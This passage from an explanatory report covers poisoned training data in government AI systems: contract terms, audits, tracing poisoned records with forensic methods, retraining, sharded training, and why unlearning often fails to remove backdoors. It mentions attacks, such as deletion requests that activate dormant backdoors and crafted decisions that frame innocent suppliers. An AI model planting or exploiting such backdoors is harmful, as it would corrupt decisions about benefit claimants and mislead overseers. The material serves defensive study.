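Here is how five of these texts compare with the eight terms. "None" means that the text, or published accounts of it, contains no such requirement.

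| Term | OMB memo M-25-22 | GSA clause | EU AI Act | UK code | Eight-nation guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage file in a named format | none | none | description of provenance | list of data sources | bill of materials |
| Signed deliveries | none | none | none | hashes of model components | hashes or signatures |
| Subcontractors and labellers | subcontractors, as an example | statements from subcontractors | labelling methods | none | subcontractors |
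| Notice of changes | agencies should consider it | 7 days, for some changes | none to the buyer | early access to new versions | none |
| Audit rights | testing | testing | regulators only | none | none |
| Deadline for reporting tampering | none | 72 hours, if it violates the clause | 15 days, for serious incidents | none | on discovery |
| Duty to retrain | return to an old version, encouraged | none | must correct or withdraw the system | none | none |
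| Return of logs | access to data, if agreed | none | supplier keeps logs for six months | none | none |

A buyer that copied all five would still have no machine-readable lineage file and no right to the contractor's training logs. The AI Act's six-month retention period applies to logs of the system in use, such as when it ran and what it produced. Six months is short even for those logs. Lopez altered court records for about five years, and an investigator who caught him in the fifth year would want logs from the first.

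### Do agencies enforce such terms?

Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies don't check whether suppliers keep their security promises. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently used required safeguards for sensitive information, and that contracting offices had no process for verifying that they did. The next year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 of 23 civilian agencies had adopted none of seven basic practices for managing risks from their technology suppliers, and that no agency had fully adopted all seven.

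A GAO audit published in February 2024 compared a machine-learning tool at the Department of Homeland Security with 11 recommended practices. The tool looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had fully adopted four practices and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which were documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and assessing whether that data was reliable. One tool doesn't show how common the problem is, but this one belonged to a department with plenty of security specialists.

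The Netherlands Court of Audit had similar results in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. Only three met all its basic requirements. Problems with the other six included weak control over their performance and the possibility of unauthorised access.

An agency can't enforce an agreement it has no copy of, and SSA had no copy of the agreements for some of its data exchanges. In January 2026 GAO recommended that agencies start collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because the agencies it reviewed had not done so systematically. Otherwise, if one contracting officer finds that a clause on data sources is too vague to enforce, the next will probably use the same wording.

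These audits mostly cover general security, and several predate the current rules, but they suggest that an agency should prefer terms that software can enforce. A program can check for the signature and lineage file when a delivery arrives, and the agency can withhold payment if either is missing. The agency then needs no audit team and doesn't have to argue over what the supplier intended. But a deadline for reporting tampering depends on the supplier noticing the tampering and admitting it, so audit rights matter more there.

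### What suppliers and their critics object to

A supplier can easily certify something that isn't true. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon in January 2021 that its security scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant calculated the score as −142 in July 2022, but the company didn't correct it until June 2023, after the government had sent a subpoena. In January 2026, OMB withdrew a policy that had required agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers that they followed secure practices, though agencies may still ask for them.

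Signing a false statement can also be expensive. In 2025 MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims in a case that its own head of security had brought as a whistleblower. A signed statement gives prosecutors a specific claim to prove false, which a vague promise to follow good practice does not. The threat of a penalty deters suppliers only if somebody eventually compares the statement with the facts, and MORSECORP's statement went uncorrected for more than two years.

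An agency can itself compare a sample of a supplier's rows with the original records at little expense. Suppose a supplier signs a statement that every row has a complete history, but 5 percent of the rows do not. If an employee picks 60 rows at random and traces each back to the original record, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But if 250 of 10 million records were poisoned, a sample of that size would include a poisoned record only about once in 670 attempts. The comparison therefore tests whether the supplier kept its promise to record the data's history, and the agency needs other methods to test whether the records are true.

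Small suppliers may struggle with the paperwork. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce burdens that could fall disproportionately on some companies. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but also "several areas that could hamper technology companies from participating" (Will, 2026). If only large companies can comply, agencies will also have fewer contractors, and each will be able to alter more of the agencies' data.

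GSA partly met this objection. Only subcontractors that handle government data take on the final clause's duties. Bruce Andrews of the chip-maker Nvidia had urged this principle on GSA, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA also capped the system shutdown costs that a contractor owes after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order. A small company with a $400,000 order would know in advance that it could owe at most $100,000 of those costs.

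An agency could go further and run the lineage and signing software on its own platform. A five-person company could then work there while the platform recorded each job and signed the result. The company would save money, and the agency would no longer depend on the company's account of how it trained the model. The platform's administrators could alter everyone's data, though, so an outside party would have to hold the root hashes.

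Suppliers also treat training data and methods as trade secrets. The June draft of GSA's clause expressly exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade-secret objection is weaker for a model trained on administrative records because most of the data belongs to the agency. The supplier can reasonably keep a training method secret, but it has less reason to hide who labelled the claims or which ones it deleted.

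The objection is stronger when a supplier adds its own data or starts from a model somebody else trained. The supplier may not know the full history itself. As one compromise, the supplier can keep the data but give the agency a root hash of it at delivery. If a dispute arises, an independent auditor can inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and check it against the root hash. The data stays hidden from the agency, and the auditor can tell if the supplier has changed it. If the developer of an outside model discloses nothing, the agency has to rely on tests or choose another model.

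GSA's clause calls a language model "fully open" only if its training data, code and weights are all available for public inspection. It exempts these models from some of its requirements on foreign control, but not models with only their weights public, which it classifies separately. This gives suppliers a small incentive to use models whose training data outsiders can examine.

### When the agency supplies the records

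All eight terms bind the contractor, but the records in this example come from the agency and its offices, which no supply contract binds. If a clerk takes a bribe to mark a fraudulent claim genuine, the contractor can deliver a perfect lineage file that traces the record back to the clerk's entry and still have met every term. Contractors may even ask for a term saying they aren't responsible for errors in the agency's data, and that request would be hard to refuse.

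Records from another agency usually come under a data-sharing agreement, which can contain the same terms. But federal agencies don't normally sue one another, so the usual remedies are to complain to senior officials or stop taking the data. A state that relies on SSA's death records can't easily stop taking them.

Some laws and policies bind the agency directly. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep records used for decisions about people accurate enough "to assure fairness to the individual". Under the EU's AI Act, a public authority that develops a high-risk system for its own use counts as the provider, so Articles 10 and 15 will apply to it as they would to a company. Canada's directive applies whether a department buys a system or builds it.

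An agency can also set terms for its own offices. Each office could name an official to sign its deliveries, keep the history of every record, and report suspected tampering within 72 hours. The model builder could refuse data from offices that didn't comply. An inspector general could check the arrangement, since there is no outside supplier who would lose money if it failed. Internal terms are weakest when the agency's leaders are responsible for the false entries, as they were when the Social Security Administration recorded living immigrants as dead.

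## What can be done when poisoned records are found after training?

Even an agency with good contract terms may learn of tampering only after it has trained a model. Suppose a benefits agency discovers on 1 September that, between 1 March and 31 May, someone used a contractor's account to falsify the outcomes of past claims. The account changed 6,000 records in that period, and most of the changes were ordinary cleaning work. On 15 June the agency trained a fraud model on a table of 1.4 million claims that included these records. The model has scored about 3,800 new claims a day since then.

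### The first steps

The agency should block the account before it tells the contractor anything. The Akhter brothers' employer evidently didn't do this when it fired them.

The agency next copies its logs of logins, database changes, training runs and model decisions to storage that the contractor can't reach, turns off automatic deletion, and sends a hash of the copy to an outside auditor. It also pauses retraining and exports to other agencies. If the logs don't show which rows each account changed, the agency knows only that the contractor had access, and has to treat all 1.4 million records as suspect instead of 6,000.

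The agency then identifies the last trusted version of the data. The snapshot from 28 February is the likely candidate, but investigators should also check the account's earlier sessions, because the tampering may have begun before the three months they have found so far. The agency can check the snapshot against a root hash held outside the agency to confirm that nobody has altered it since February. If the database keeps old versions of each record, the agency can restore only the 6,000 records to their February versions. Otherwise it has to restore the whole February backup and lose six months of genuine outcomes, or about 700,000 claims.

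Finally, the agency lists every dataset and model that used the altered versions, using a query like the one that found the models trained on Maria's false death record. The list should include test data, because false outcomes in it would make a repaired model look worse than it is. Without lineage records, someone has to ask each team what it copied, and will probably miss a model built by an employee who has left.

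The agency also needs a replacement for the fraud model in the meantime. It could return to the version it used before March, if it kept a copy. Employees could instead spend five minutes checking each claim, which would take about 42 people.

### From a wrong decision back to the records

An investigation can also start with a single decision that looks wrong. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method for tracing such a decision in a neural network back to the training records responsible for it. It works by elimination:

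1. For each training record, the software estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from that record.
2. It sorts the records into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster, then repeats the wrong decision. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the software sets that cluster aside as innocent.
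4. It divides the remaining records and repeats the process until it can't set any more aside.

In one backdoor test on small photographs, the poisoned model's average loss on the wrong answer corresponded to a 91 percent probability for that answer. The figure rose to 98 percent after the model forgot an unpoisoned cluster and fell to 0.1 percent after it forgot the poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested the software on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4 percent of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned records. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a computer with one graphics card. The dataset most like a government table had 600,000 rows, each describing a computer program with 2,351 numbers and a label of malicious or harmless. The software found 98 percent of the poisoned rows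 in under an hour and wrongly flagged few clean ones. When spectral signatures were used against the same attack, only 2 percent of the rows they flagged were poisoned.

The method may work less well for agencies than it did in these tests. In the image backdoor tests, the attacker had poisoned 10 percent of the training data, whereas 1,000 false claims would be 0.07 percent of the table in this example. The method also needs a neural network. With a tree-based model, the agency could instead retrain without each suspect account's records and see whether the decision changes.

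Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a wrong decision so that the tracing software identifies an innocent supplier as the source. They would assign blame only with a reliable record of where the data came from and a person to confirm the result. The software returns a list of rows, so the agency still needs lineage records to learn that, say, 950 of them came from one contractor's account.

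Later researchers extended the idea to other kinds of training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a wrong prediction to the participants who sent poisoned updates in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that such methods typically assume gradient information was saved during training. An agency that discards this information after each round therefore can't use these methods later.

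For fine-tuned language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect precision in finding 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, while gradient-based methods did poorly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), removing the harmful examples and retraining cut a backdoor's success rate to 5 percent, compared with 81 percent after removing harmless examples that contained the same trigger. The search therefore has to start from a case where the trigger produced the harmful answer, which an agency may not have if it has only noticed a general fall in accuracy.

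### Retraining from a clean version

Retraining from scratch on the cleaned table removes the influence of every record the agency has taken out. This is quick for most fraud models, since a tree-based model can usually learn from a million rows in minutes. An agency that has fine-tuned a language model on case notes can go back to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

It is hard to know which records to remove. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that any poison left in the training data can put the backdoor back into the retrained model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1 percent of the training data had been manipulated. Even when the researchers knew 80 percent of the manipulated examples, retraining without them did not remove the harm.

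The agency can reduce this risk by treating all 6,000 of the account's changes as suspect, instead of only those it can prove false. Leaving them all out would remove 0.4 percent of the table. The agency can do this only if its lineage data identifies who changed each row.

The poisoned model's decisions may also have become training data. If it scored a fraudulent claim as safe, nobody investigated the claim, and the database may now list it as genuine. By 1 September the model had scored about 300,000 claims. The agency should leave their outcomes out of the new table until it has checked them, or the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. The agency should also keep a copy of the poisoned model, because investigators will need it to trace decisions and find the people affected.

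### Retraining one segment

When a model takes weeks to train, developers need a faster repair than full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the table into segments, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. The models exchange nothing during training, so a false record can affect only the model for its own segment.

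Suppose the full training takes 40 hours and the developer uses 20 equal segments. If all the poison is in one segment, the developer retrains one model in two hours, a twentieth of the original time. If there is poison in every segment, the developer has to retrain all 20 models and saves nothing. With records assigned to segments at random, this happens quickly:

| False records | Average number of segments affected | Training time saved |
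|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 8 of 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 18.5 of 20 | 8% |
| 100 | 19.9 of 20 | under 1% |

An attack with 1,000 false records would almost certainly reach every segment. Assigning records by source, with one segment for each office, is better. The repair would then take two hours if the contractor's account served one office, and 22 hours if it served 11 of the 20. This arrangement is the same as giving each agency one vote, and has the same drawbacks. Segmenting by claim date would work less well, because the account could have been used to alter old claims from any year.

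The developer can save more time by feeding each segment to its model in slices and storing a copy of the model before adding each new slice. Suppose there are ten slices, and each stage of training covers all the slices added so far. If the poisoned records are in the eighth slice, the developer can restart from the copy made after the seventh and repeat about half the work for that segment. Slicing requires a model that learns in stages, as a neural network does. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), dividing the data into segments without slicing them works for any model, including decision trees.

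Segmenting doesn't always reduce computation. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that SISA took more computation on average than ordinary retraining for random forests. According to the paper, the reason may be the special type of forest used for SISA, which has to rebuild some of its trees after each deletion.

### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the finished model. Researchers developed it largely to help companies comply with privacy law by deleting one person's data without retraining, and many hoped it would also remove poison.

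Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a language model. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real agency would seldom have, and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining. In one test, they poisoned 1,250 of 50,000 training images to lower overall accuracy.

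| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new model with the old one as its teacher | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training on the poisoned images | 10%, no better than guessing |

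Continuing to train the model on clean data, which looks like an inexpensive repair, typically failed against targeted attacks even though the model's accuracy stayed high. An agency that tested only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked, and a fraudulent claim that the attack was designed to get approved would still go through.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also shift the parameters in a direction that clean examples barely affect. In the earlier backdoor example, the trigger was an amount ending in an unusual number of pence. If no honest claim has that ending, further training on honest claims does little to change what the model learned about it.

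The usual test of unlearning can also give misleading results. It checks whether the model still responds to the deleted records as it does to records it was trained on, and most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and found traces of it in the model after unlearning with every method. An agency could run the same test on a spare copy of its model before paying a contractor for unlearning.

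*MUBox* (2025) confirmed that success varies significantly with the type of poisoning and the setting. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) introduced a method that doesn't need the original training data, and across six image tests it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to about 2 percent. However, the model lost 3 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, while retraining removed the backdoor with no loss. Ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoor's success rate at 100 percent in all six tests.

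Unlearning can sometimes work better than retraining when the agency has found only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, selective synaptic dampening removed a simple backdoor using only 10 percent of the manipulated examples. The method weakens the parts of a network most affected by the known poison. This result doesn't seem to hold for attacks in general. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80 percent of the poison.

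There are also mathematical limits on unlearning methods that use only the records to be forgotten. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that two models trained on the same data in a different order can drift apart as such a method runs, so it can't bring both to the result that retraining would give. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that unlearning from the deleted records alone is not always possible.

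The outlook is better for simple models. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, give a method with proven guarantees for least-squares models, which fit a weighted sum of the columns. Its results come close to those of retraining, but it uses only a small sample of the remaining data. Because such models are quick to retrain, the method is mainly useful when the agency no longer has the full table.

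An attacker may even exploit unlearning itself. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) shows that deletion requests can activate a dormant backdoor, so an agency should test a model again after any unlearning. On this evidence, the agency should retrain whenever it can, and use unlearning as a stopgap for a model too large to retrain quickly.

### Decisions the model has already made

Repairing the model doesn't undo earlier decisions, such as sending a claimant to the fraud team in July. To find the people affected, the agency can run the poisoned and repaired models on the 300,000 claims scored since 15 June, using each claim's data as it stood when it was first scored. If the results differ for 1 percent, caseworkers have 3,000 claims to review. Some differences will be due to chance, because even two models trained on the same clean table give slightly different results. The agency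 could train several clean models and start with the claims for which all of them give a different result from the poisoned one.

The agency should first help people who wrongly lost money. People who were wrongly paid may not have known about the tampering, so the agency should check the facts before asking for the money back.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when a government skips that check. A faulty algorithm, not poisoning, produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025). The government paid most of the refunds in late 2020 and further settlement money in September 2022, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a court approved another A$475 million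 in compensation in June 2026. Repayments and compensation total A$2.4 billion.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, had to reverse a smaller set of decisions in 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC suspended child benefit for 23,794 people because Home Office flight data suggested they had left the country. The data included trips that people had cancelled and missed those who came home by ferry or across the Irish border. HMRC had also dropped an early check of payroll records that had removed 12 percent of the matches in a pilot. Here too the cause was not poisoning, and HMRC says its staff, not software, made the decisions.

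By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59 percent of the claims as eligible and 38 percent as fraudulent or incorrect. To put things right, it:

- stopped opening new cases at the end of October, about two weeks after the problems became clear;
- compared the suspended claims with payroll records, and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November;
- set up a telephone team and let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents;
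- apologised, and gave people four more weeks to send evidence;
- offered compensation, which came to £3,200 for 51 people by April.

HMRC told Parliament that it had backdated the restored payments. It had finished 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. The telephone option made this faster, but the National Audit Office thinks it probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 59 percent may not have been eligible.

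HMRC knew exactly whose payments it had suspended and could check them against an independent register, two advantages that an agency with a poisoned model might lack. But it noticed only after the rollout had begun that its data from the Home Office match covered five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. A lineage entry giving the date range of each match would have shown the difference on the first day.

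The agency must also correct the copies it has sent elsewhere. A fresh download fixes another agency's database but not the models already trained on the old copy. The agency should therefore send a notice listing the false record versions and the dates when they were current, and ask each recipient to confirm which tables and models used them. Recipients that passed the records on need to forward the notice to whoever received them.

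### When the model reads live records

If a tabular foundation model reads live records, removing the false rows corrects its next prediction without retraining. Past decisions are harder to check. If the attacker has already deleted the false rows and the agency kept no snapshot, the agency can't rerun a past decision to see whether those rows affected it.

Alparslan recommends logging which rows each prediction uses. This log would preserve the evidence if the database also kept old row versions. It may also deter insiders, because they could no longer count on deleting what they had entered. If each prediction uses 2,000 rows and the agency stores an eight-byte version number for each row, logging 3,800 predictions a day would take about 22 gigabytes a year. Alparslan also calls for limits on who can write to the table's source.

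Poisoned documents can also affect a language model that looks up documents before answering. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a method that found over 90 percent of the poisoned documents for nearly all the models tested. The method needs the documents the model retrieved, so it can't help if they have been deleted and the agency kept no copy.

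An agency with neither snapshots nor a log of changes can only review past decisions on their merits. Reviewing three months of claims at five minutes each would take about 29,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people. The agency could start with claims decided while the contractor's account was logged in, if it kept the login records.
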